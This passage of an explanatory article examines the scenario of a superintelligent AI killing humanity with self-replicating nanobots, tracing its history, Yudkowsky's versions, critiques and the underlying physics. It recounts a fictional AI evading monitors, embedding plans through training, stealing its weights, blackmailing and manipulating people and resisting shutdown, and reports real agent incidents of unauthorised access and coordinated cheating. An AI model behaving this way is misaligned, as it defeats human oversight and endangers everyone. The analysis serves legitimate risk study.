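# Could AI Use Nanotechnology to Kill Everyone? The Nanobot Extinction Scenario and How Seriously It Is Taken

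## The claim and where it came from

The nanobot extinction scenario is one account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. In its simplest form, an AI far more capable than any person designs microscopic machines that copy themselves and arranges for someone to make the first batch. The machines spread across the world, and the AI uses them to kill everyone. Nobody has built such a machine, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. The scenario still appears regularly in writing about AI risk, sometimes because the writer thinks it could happen and sometimes only to illustrate what a vastly more intelligent opponent might be able to do. If the machines turned out to be impossible, the prediction would be wrong, but people who think AI could cause extinction in other ways could still hold that view.

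### The machines and their sizes

The AI in the scenario is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including science and strategy. It would make its machines using molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects by positioning molecules with precise mechanical control. This is also often called atomically precise manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, point out that it does not exist and may not be feasible. Companies already sell coatings, fine particles and transistors as nanotechnology, but these products are made by other methods, though at the same length scale.

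That method is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold the reacting parts and push them together at a chosen spot, so that a chemical bond forms or breaks only there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a flask collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions that favour the wanted reaction. The nearest existing tool to such a machine is the scanning probe microscope, which has a very sharp tip that images single atoms and can sometimes move them. Nanotechnology advocates usually have diamondoid in mind as the building material. Chemists use that word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but the advocates use it for any stiff, densely bonded material that resembles diamond. Such materials would consist largely of carbon, so living things are a possible source of raw material.

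A nanofactory is a hypothetical machine that uses mechanosynthesis to build products, including copies of itself. *Engines of Creation 2.0*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2006), describes one that weighs ten kilograms and makes its own weight in products within hours. A replicator is any machine or organism, such as a bacterium, that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Copying itself would give a tiny machine global reach. In notes on a conversation with the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (2014) writes that one factory copying itself daily could become a billion in a month. Thirty doublings make 2^30, about 1.07 billion, if raw materials never run short. A nanobot is a hypothetical microscopic machine that can move and act, and in the extinction scenarios it is also a replicator.

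Microscopic objects vary widely in size. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. An atom is roughly 0.2 nanometres across, a typical protein about 5, a common bacterium about 1,000 and a human cell 10,000 to 20,000. If an atom were the size of a one-centimetre marble, a protein would be the size of a football, a bacterium would be as long as an Olympic swimming pool and a human cell would be half a kilometre or more across. Writers usually describe nanobots as close to bacteria in size. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that even a basic self-copying machine would need at least 70 million atoms, which would make it large and intricate by molecular standards. It would have about the same mass as the smallest cells that can live on their own, which are some 140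 nanometres wide.

### Drexler's warning and the grey goo image

The physicist Richard Feynman speculated about atomic-scale engineering in a 1959 lecture, and Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Most of the book is hopeful. Its central device, the assembler, would position molecules to build almost anything, and Drexler expected it to lead to cheap goods, new medicine and easier space travel. A later chapter, "Engines of Destruction", treats replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as threats to human life and to life in general. Drexler also expected AI to speed up engineering, but he worried most about states using these technologies.

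Drexler's argument about replicators was ecological. Living things compete for energy and material, and evolution has not necessarily produced the best competitors. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell could crowd out real ones. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The machines could do this without malice if they were better than natural organisms at gathering what they needed and hard enough to stop. Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name conveyed how something able to wipe out all life could still be less interesting than crabgrass.

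Twenty years later, in a letter that opens the anniversary edition, Drexler complained that readers had misunderstood him. He had explained in 1986 that sensibly designed assemblers would depend on specially prepared materials and so be harmless, and he had since concluded that nobody needs tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. Meanwhile, the popular image had become one of bug-like "nanobots" that would inevitably run out of control and eat the world. His complaint is partly fair, because films and novels added the idea that disaster was inevitable, but the danger itself appears in his own passage on omnivorous bacteria.

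Freitas proposed a more sober name for the same outcome, global ecophagy, meaning the eating of the ecosystem. He also explained that the machines would consume living matter in particular because it supplies both carbon and fuel. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of the human body by weight but only about 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, and ordinary rock offers very little usable energy.

### Joy and Bostrom

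Freitas wrote in April 2000, the month grey goo reached a general readership. In the *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had enjoyed reading Drexler in the 1980s, but conversations with physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he put the matter aside. In 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he reread Drexler's book and found its safeguards naive.

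Joy argued that the three technologies share the ability to self-replicate. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He also argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor scarce ingredients. Small groups could therefore use them with knowledge alone, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The dangers he described included terrorism, military use and laboratory accidents, and he did not separate them very carefully.

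The essay also contains an early description of a different threat, one that doesn't involve nanobots. Joy quotes a passage that he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and then learned was by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Researchers now call this kind of process gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work, decisions and institutions without a sudden attack.

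Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle later answered, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that doing so would make the world more dangerous. They argued that attempts to block the work would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might otherwise build defences. Both sides assumed that the technology was possible and that humans would be the ones to misuse it.

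The philosopher Nick Bostrom put these fears into an academic framework in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He then listed sudden ways this could happen, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom offered the ordering as a basis for discussion and gave no numbers for individual entries, so it shows only how he judged the risks in 2002.

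In the scenario Bostrom ranked first, bacterium-sized robots feed on organic matter and could destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sun. He ranked it first partly because he judged that a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against one, which implies that attackers would have the advantage for a time. Like Joy, he noted that the technology would be hard to police because it needs no rare isotopes or easily spotted factories. He added that even if no terrorist got hold of it, rival states might arm themselves with it and then have strong reasons to strike first.

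### From rival danger to tool of an AI

Bostrom listed nanotechnology and superintelligence separately. He argued that humanity should want superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks, including those from nanotechnology. In his view, it could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would soon follow the first dangerous replicators.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had taken a stronger form of this position. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and AI as the way to prevent this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He planned to build a "seed AI" before nanotechnological warfare became capable of destroying humanity. This program would start out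 less intelligent than a human and redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed us. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, collects similar arguments by Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It also quotes a message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival, on a timetable that has since passed.

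Within a decade Yudkowsky had reversed his view of how AI would affect the danger from nanotechnology. By 2008 he was describing molecular nanotechnology as something an unfriendly AI would obtain for itself, perhaps within weeks, and then use to rearrange the world without needing anyone's help or permission. His estimate of what nanotechnology could do was nearly the same, and he still believed a superintelligence could develop it quickly, the premise that had made AI look like a rescuer. But he had lost confidence that the AI would be on our side, and a hostile AI could use the same ability to attack us. Bostrom's paper already contained the elements of this scenario. It mentions in passing that a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced might rapidly "perfect nanotechnological designs" and impose its will on everyone else.

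Writers on AI risk gradually stopped treating nanobots as a separate danger and began treating them as a tool that a superintelligence could use, although Bostrom (2009) still listed nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent machines separately. This made the scenario stronger in one respect, because a highly skilled designer with a fixed goal replaced the careless laboratory. But accepting the scenario now requires believing that a superintelligence will exist, that it will be hostile or indifferent, and that it can quickly invent a technology that human researchers have pursued for decades.

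### Accident, weapon and AI attack

Three claims have come out of this history, and people who argue about "nanobots" often have different ones in mind. The first is accidental runaway replication, the original grey goo, in which a machine that can live off the natural environment escapes control without anyone intending it. Advocates and worriers come close to agreeing about this claim. Bostrom listed several ways to prevent such an accident: avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. Freitas thought machines able to eat the whole biosphere were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, because building them would take long and purposeful effort. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also concluded that designers would have to make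 grey goo machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether they could. Bostrom's reservation was that military pressure can override good engineering practice, as it did with nuclear technology, where arsenals on alert exist alongside reactors that cannot destroy the world.

Deliberate human use of nanoweapons is a separate risk, because the difficulty of building the machine is no safeguard against someone who is trying to build it. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technology enthusiasts, one poster conceded in a message headed *Re: Major Technologies* that defensive systems might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but expected "military red goo" to beat them every time. Such a weapon need not threaten the whole species, however. Joy supposed that an attacker could confine the damage to one region or one genetically distinct group. A paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud,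 archived by the Foresight Institute, considers a self-copying germ that kills people with certain DNA patterns. Gubrud thought it was possible but would make a poor military weapon, because it would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose war machine runs without people.

That objection applies only partly to an AI that deliberately used nanobots. A germ that kills all humans endangers any human who releases it, while a computer program has no body to infect, though it would still need something to keep its power and hardware going. So an argument against one claim does not necessarily apply to another. Even if grey goo will not leak out of a laboratory, a state or an AI might still make something dangerous on purpose, and a nanofactory that can never run wild could still produce weapons for whoever controls it.

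The AI version also needs a motive. The usual explanation is that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it pursues whatever goal its training or programming gave it, and that goal may conflict with human survival in ways nobody foresaw. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A more general reason is competition for resources. In an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, the imagined AI exists to make paperclips, and it could make more of them by using the atoms in human bodies. People might also stop an AI from achieving its goal by switching it off or changing the goal, so whatever the goal is, the AI has a reason to remove them, or at least their power to interfere. By the same logic, it would hide its aims and appear friendly until it was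 nearly certain of winning. A weapon that spreads unseen and strikes everywhere at once would suit that strategy well.

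## How the scenarios run and what they are used to argue

The best-known accounts of an AI attacking with nanobots come from Yudkowsky, and each is only a few sentences long. He changed the details over the years, and in 2025 he gave the machines a different place in the story. Critics and defenders sometimes misunderstand each other because they have different versions in mind.

### From mail-order proteins to "diamondoid bacteria"

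A version Yudkowsky was using by about 2016 starts with a superintelligence looking for the fastest way to gain power over the physical world, rather than money. It works out how to predict the shapes proteins fold into, then emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order. The companies send back proteins that, when mixed, form an artificial version of the ribosome, the machine in cells that builds proteins from genetic instructions. The AI controls this device with sound. The device builds a second generation of nanotechnology, which builds a third, which makes diamondoid products.

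The story needs these stages because no existing factory can make diamondoid machinery. Commercial laboratories can make proteins, so the AI starts with those and uses each set of tools to build a stronger, more precise one.

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle most kinds of mental work.) The second item retells the story with a human helper. The AI gets access to the internet, orders its proteins by email, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix them in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a first nanofactory, which builds the machines that kill everyone.

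*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage that made this version famous. In it, the machines are "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen found in air. They might join up into tiny rockets or jets and ride the jet stream around the world. Then they get into human bloodstreams, hide and "strike on a timer". Yudkowsky added that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

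Yudkowsky also used the 2022 version to answer critics who had asked how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without a computer the size of a planet. He remarked that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He was right that the objection had lost its force, but predicting a protein's shape is easier than designing a set of proteins that will assemble themselves into a working factory, so AlphaFold 2 supports only the first part of the scenario.

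Yudkowsky told the story to illustrate his general claim that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonably fast way of affecting the world would not find it hard to become both overwhelmingly powerful and independent of human infrastructure. The nanomachines in the story therefore both kill people and replace the mines, factories and power stations that people run.

Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology to indicate how capable a dangerous AI would be. His examples of systems that people must get right on the first try include one smart enough to build a "nanosystem" and to pay a human to put the ingredients together. He also thought that the makers of a safe AI would need to use it for some drastic act to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His stock example was a swarm of nanomachines that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't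 recommend this, and offered it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. If nanotechnology of this kind can't be built, neither this example nor his example of an attack would work.

### The story in the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second of its three parts is about an AI called Sable. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes this part as a science-fiction story with suitable warnings that it is only an example. The plot is much longer and slower than the 2022 scenario, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes it chapter by chapter.

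A company named Galvanic trains Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable's reasoning changes into a form that the company's monitoring systems can't interpret, and it concludes that it could achieve more if it were free. It can't escape directly, but Galvanic will use the night's work for further training, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems. The training builds its plan into every later copy. When Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the file containing the trained model and run a hidden copy on 2,000 GPUs obtained through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. Over the following months Sable earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, promotes robotics, and gains access to biology laboratories by bribing researchers and funding disreputable labs.

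Sable is not yet a superintelligence. It wants to improve itself, but it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to do so without changing its goals. It also still depends on people to keep its hardware running, and fears they will build a rival AI. It solves both problems with an engineered virus that causes a mild cold and, about a month later, cancer. Patients need individually designed treatments, and only Sable's public version can design enough of them. The world devotes all its GPUs to running Sable, and Sable decides whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and when the cancers return, humanoid robots take over the jobs of the dead.

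Nanotechnology appears only in the last chapter of the story, three years after Sable left the laboratory. By then Sable understands how its own mind works and redesigns itself repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence. In about a week of experiments it builds improved ribosomes, then uses them to develop diamond-hard replicators made of the elements in air, which might double in number every hour. It then builds so many fusion reactors that their waste heat boils the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AI would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, but that even if it didn't, the heat, the loss of crops or the blocking of sunlight would kill them.

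Some readers praised the book because they thought Yudkowsky had dropped exotic nanotechnology as the main threat. They were right about the takeover, which Sable achieves with hacking, manipulation, a virus and robots, but the book still ends with replicators, which arrive after humanity has already lost. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says that Sable kills off humanity with a "mega-cancer", but in the book the disease kills a great many people and leaves the others dependent on Sable, and some are still alive when the replicators arrive. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with the group's own video version, notes that the book's pandemic comes in several waves, a detail the video leaves out.

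*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, confirms that the takeover scenario leaves out nanotechnology on purpose. The AI in it has no general ability to build with atomic precision, "either via ribosomes or via mechanosynthesis". The supplement still considers the most likely result of building a superintelligence to be that it finds some technology "at least as powerful as nanotech" and humanity loses at once, but says this guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument.

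The supplement contains an updated version of the 2022 attack. Replicators spread invisibly through the air until almost everyone has inhaled at least one, except perhaps people who have spent the past month in a submarine. On a timer, they all release botulinum toxin. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a version in which the machines don't target humans but kill them by using up the Earth's resources. So the book changed how they present the danger more than what they believe. If Asterisk's *More Was Possible* is right that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell a case their circle made mostly between 2005 and 2008, their general views had changed little.

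Moving nanotechnology to the end lets a reader who thinks replicators are impossible accept the story up to Sable's victory. But the takeover depends on other speculative inventions. The virus must reliably cause a dozen types of cancer after a delay, and the robots must be good enough to replace dead workers in a collapsing economy. Sable also needs human help for years, and could give itself away by mistake during that time.

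*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews how the book had aged a year after publication, concentrating on software. It covers agents that can do hours of programming work, an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state, and OpenAI agents that got onto the internet without permission and later broke into other companies. These agents also coordinated in groups to cheat on tasks and gather resources. In a similar incident involving Anthropic, an AI manipulated people. These events resemble the early chapters of the Sable story, in which copies of an AI escape, cooperate and recruit human help. They are also relevant to the 2022 version, which depends on an AI persuading a stranger to mix its proteins, but they don't show whether anyone, human or AI, could build a replicator.

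### Six conditions for the attack to work

For the nanobot attack to succeed, six conditions must all hold. The machines must be physically possible, and the AI must be able to design them. Someone must build the first ones without anybody noticing in time. The machines must be able to spread across the world, and they must kill everyone. The AI must be able to survive without the people who keep it running.

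Yudkowsky and Soares support the first condition by pointing to living cells, which already copy themselves, and to Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book with calculations of what machines built by mechanosynthesis could do. They are more cautious about the second. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they acknowledge that a technology can be possible in principle but still beyond the first AIs that surpass humans. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could manage it, because the work seems to them to be mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. Someone who expects constant surprises from chemistry will put the probability much lower.

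The amount of testing also affects whether the AI could go unnoticed. One order of proteins and one beaker would attract little attention. But if the first batch failed, the AI would need more orders and more helpers, and each new attempt could make someone suspicious. Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" that nobody could train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, because that would cost too much. An AI working in secret could risk far fewer failures, so the plan depends on its designs working almost immediately.

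To spread, the machines would have to copy themselves outdoors, in changing weather and light, using only sunlight and air for energy and materials. This is much harder than copying themselves in a vat of prepared chemicals, and the assemblers that Drexler considered sensible could not do it.

Killing everyone is harder than it first appears, because a machine the size of a bacterium can't carry a lethal dose of poison. According to the supplement, the lethal dose of botulinum toxin is a millionth of a gram. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so a single dose weighs about as much as a million bacteria. One inhaled machine would have to multiply inside the body first, or make the toxin there from the victim's own tissue. At the hourly doubling rate that Yudkowsky and Soares derive from *Nanosystems*, one machine would become about a million in twenty hours. The plan could still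 work, but only if the machines can replicate inside a living person, undetected by the immune system, as well as in the open air.

The last condition is that the AI would want to carry out the attack. AI Impacts, a research group, responded to Yudkowsky's image of everybody dropping dead at once by pointing out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself as well, because people operate the power grid and make the chips. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the replicators are supposed to take over all that work. But then they must be able to build and run an industrial economy, and a machine that could kill people might be unable to do that. The objection also doesn't rule out an attack, because an AI that misjudged its own needs, or didn't care about surviving, could kill everyone and then fail.

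### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky called the 2022 scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone, meaning that whatever the AI actually did would be at least as effective. He believes the plan in the scenario would work. A superintelligence could think of the same plan, and would use a different one only if it were better.

The argument explains why objections to the details don't trouble him much. If a chemist showed that the machines could never ride the jet stream, an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know this too and would spread them some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares use a chess comparison for the same purpose in the coda to the Sable story. They argue that a person playing against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict who will win. According to SuperSummary, they treat everything in the story except the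 ending as speculative illustration.

The phrase "lower bound" has a second use in this debate, which is easily confused with the first. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what small machines can do, because evolution is limited in what it can produce and protein is a weak material. They treat *Nanosystems* as a higher lower bound, because Drexler chose cautious assumptions. For instance, he analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones. Yudkowsky uses these claims about physics to support his claim about strategy.

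A plan sets a lower bound on what an AI could achieve only if the plan would work. If diamondoid replicators turned out to be impossible, the scenario would not be a cautious estimate of the danger, and the lower bound would fall to the next-best plan that somebody could show to be feasible. That plan might still be deadly, but somebody would have to make the case for it separately. The chess comparison has a similar weakness. People trust Stockfish to win because it has played an enormous number of games under fixed rules and from an equal starting position. It would lose to any competent player if it had only a king left against a queen, and much of the disagreement about AI is about what the starting position would be.

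Yudkowsky is right, though, that the wider case doesn't mention nanobots or need them as a premise. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, sets out MIRI's case in five points. It argues that AI will not stop at human-level ability, that superintelligent AI will probably pursue goals, that these will probably be the wrong ones, that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous, and that sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent a catastrophe. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a ten-point statement of the same outlook, begins with the power of general intelligence, in particular of an AI that can do science and engineering. Nanotechnology is one example of what that power might produce. The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal still depends on some belief about what it could physically do, and someone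 who rejects nanobots will want another example.

### Are such stories unfalsifiable?

A critic who disproves one plan and is told that the AI would use another may wonder whether anything could count against the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about the book as a whole in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think its work will destroy the world.

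Their essay attacks the book's theory of motives and doesn't discuss nanotechnology. According to that theory, AIs trained by present methods will develop preferences alien to ours and kill us while pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors object that Yudkowsky and Soares support this with parables and an analogy to evolution, and with almost no research on real systems. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train an AI repeatedly until it behaves that way. The essay compares this reply to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The three conclude that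 a theory that can fit any observation in this way is closer to theology than to science.

The essay also discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of bad behaviour, which include blackmail in a test, cheating at coding and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and his co-authors consider these human failings and therefore poor evidence of alien drives. One reader replied under the essay that this hardly matters for safety, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could be disastrous too. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so people have to rely partly on logical argument before they can collect evidence. That is a reasonable point about handling a future risk, but the theory becomes harder to test beforehand the later the behaviour is supposed to appear.

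The charge of unfalsifiability is only half right when applied to nanobots. The 2022 scenario is quite specific, and several of its steps are open to calculation or experiment. Chemists can test whether a tip can assemble diamondoid parts, and biologists can test whether designed proteins assemble as planned. But critics cannot disprove the broader claim that *some* plan would work by eliminating plans one at a time, because there is always another to consider. They would need to find something that limits all of them, such as a long period in which any AI must depend on human labour. Evidence can still make the claim more or less probable, depending on whether AIs keep failing at the abilities that every plan requires or keep acquiring them.

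Some evidence of that kind emerged after the essay was published. The incidents that Yudkowsky and colleagues list from the summer of 2026 include AI agents acquiring resources and internet access they had not been given. This counts against a simple reading of the cookie comparison, because there is now specific evidence that some AIs work against their operators' wishes. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AIs would want to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors had already named reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to get a high score, as one of the more plausible future risks, and agents that coordinate to cheat on tasks fit that description fairly well.

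Nanotechnology also matters to another argument in the essay, although the essay doesn't mention the connection. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because an AI that can defeat humanity will do so before anyone can correct it. Barnett and his co-authors reply that there is a long continuum between a powerless system and one that can take over the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through this middle range and that people will be able to notice and fix problems.

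How much time people would have depends partly on whether nanobots are possible. A machine that doubles every hour and needs only sunlight and air could turn a small lead into a permanent victory, and the supplement suggests that a lead of a few months might be enough. An AI without such machines might first have to build mines, factories and power stations where people could see them. So refuting the nanobot scenario should make people somewhat more hopeful about getting a second chance, though it would not remove the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject even that hope, since they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence either way.

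### Adding up the steps and the routes

Both sides make informal arguments about probability. As a made-up example, suppose that a hostile superintelligence exists and that each of the six conditions has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. So a person can think every step is more likely than not and still expect the plan to fail.

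Now suppose the AI has five independent routes to killing everyone, each with the same 12 per cent chance of success. The chance that every route fails is 0.88 to the fifth power, or about 53 per cent, which leaves about a 47 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about engineering when they write that a thousand approaches can fail and one success will still be enough.

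Real routes would not be independent, however. Every one of them requires the AI to avoid detection, for instance, and to survive without people. If the five routes share two of their six conditions, the 47 per cent falls to about 37. If they share all six, they are really a single route and the figure is 12 per cent again. The results also change a great deal with the number chosen for each step:

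| Chance of each step | One route | Five independent routes | Five routes sharing two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 8% | 7% |
| 70% | 12% | 47% | 37% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% | 81% |

A sceptic who lists doubtful steps can therefore make a strong case against the nanobot scenario without showing much about extinction in general. To substantially lower the overall estimate of extinction risk, the sceptic would also have to examine the other routes, or find a doubtful condition that they all depend on. Someone who appeals to many possible routes has to show that they are different and that each has a real chance of working, and can't just assume a 12 per cent chance for a route that nobody has described.

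The steps within a single route are probably linked as well, because they all depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose people are equally likely to build either of two superintelligences. The more capable one has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, and the other has a 45 per cent chance. The average chance per step is still 70 per cent, but the chance that a single route succeeds is now 37 per cent instead of 12. Having five routes raises it only to 52 per cent. Almost all of that risk comes from the more capable AI, which would probably need only one route. On these assumptions, the risk depends much more on which kind of AI people build than on how many routes it has.

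## What physics and chemistry calculations show about self-replicating machines

Physical possibility is the easiest of the six conditions to check by calculation, and the most thorough attempt is still Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis. Drexler used established physics and chemistry to estimate how well his designs would work, and did no experiments. Most of the sixteen chapters describe how the machines would behave once they existed, and only the last two discuss how anyone might become able to build them.

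### What Drexler calculated

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of what such machines could do, and *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) goes through it item by item. According to the list, a machine would place reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, half the width of an atom, and each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A complete manufacturing system could produce a kilogram of goods in under three hours and build a copy of itself just as quickly.

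Such small machines could work quickly because their parts travel very short distances. In one of Drexler's designs, as Freitas summarizes it, a robot arm of about four million atoms moves its tip at one centimetre a second. The tip travels only about 10 nanometres per operation, so it can do a million operations a second. Two such arms could assemble 70 million atoms, Freitas's estimate for the smallest self-copying machine, in 35 seconds. He allowed about 100 seconds for the full copying process. For a more general manufacturing system, he used Drexler's figure of about 1,000 seconds to produce its own mass.

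A single arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 30 billion years to assemble 20 grams of diamond. Drexler's solution is convergent assembly, in which vast numbers of tiny devices make tiny blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on until the product is big enough to hold. He calculates that a one-kilogram system would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour and give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Rintamaki, a Stanford student who hopes to carry out some of the missing experiments, finds that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would be slower and weaker. He is most sceptical about convergent assembly, because nobody has come close to building such a chain of machines and the losses in its motors, gears and sensors could add up.

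### Thermal motion and stiffness

At room temperature atoms never keep still, so a machine that places molecules has to cope with the shaking of its own parts. Some early critics thought this would make molecular machines impossible. Drexler's defence is to make the machines stiff. The size of the shaking follows from a standard result in physics:

σ = √(kT/k_s)

Here σ is the typical distance the tip strays from its intended position in any one direction, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and T is the temperature in kelvins. The stiffness, k_s, is the force needed to push the tip aside divided by the distance it moves. The formula comes from treating the arm as a spring. Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½kT, and a spring displaced by σ stores ½k_sσ², so setting the two equal gives the formula.

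At 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres, and a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre gives about 0.2 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the stiff arm wobbles by a small fraction of a bond length. The floppy arm wobbles by more than a full bond length and can easily reach the wrong atom.

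The error rate changes even more sharply. If an operation fails whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off target in one particular direction, the floppy arm would fail about 60 per cent of the time and the stiff arm about once in a million operations. Even the stiff arm would fail too often for a replicator, because a machine that places 70 million atoms one by one would make about 60 mistakes in each copy. Doubling the stiffness to 20 newtons per metre reduces the failure rate to less than one in 200 billion, so nearly every copy would be free of mistakes of this kind.

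An arm with ordinary proportions can be this stiff if it is made of diamond. A solid diamond bar 100 nanometres long, fixed at one end, reaches 10 newtons per metre when it is about 14 nanometres thick. A bar of the same size in a material a hundred times softer reaches only 0.1 newtons per metre, and most proteins and plastics are softer still. Cooling is a poor substitute for stiffness, since the softer arm would have to be at 3 kelvin to be as steady as the diamond one at room temperature. This is why Drexler wanted diamondoid. It is also a difficulty for Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, in which the first nanofactory is made of protein and must hold its parts steady enough to build something harder.

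Rintamaki agrees with Drexler that positional uncertainty is manageable, and that quantum effects add little to it for stiff parts larger than a nanometre. The physicist Richard Jones had raised positional uncertainty, mechanosynthesis and error correction as problems in his book *Soft Machines*, but Rintamaki thinks Drexler had already addressed them in *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki is more worried about friction. Surfaces in Drexler's designs slide past each other at very high frequencies, and researchers have since found that such surfaces can lose energy in ways he did not account for. However, experiments in 2004 confirmed Drexler's prediction of superlubricity, an extremely low friction between certain atomically smooth surfaces.

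Rintamaki also criticizes Drexler's assumption that a damaged part will fail immediately and be easy to detect. In a large system, some parts might deteriorate slowly and keep working, but badly. Spare parts and internal sensors would help, but they would also make the machine larger and harder to copy.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

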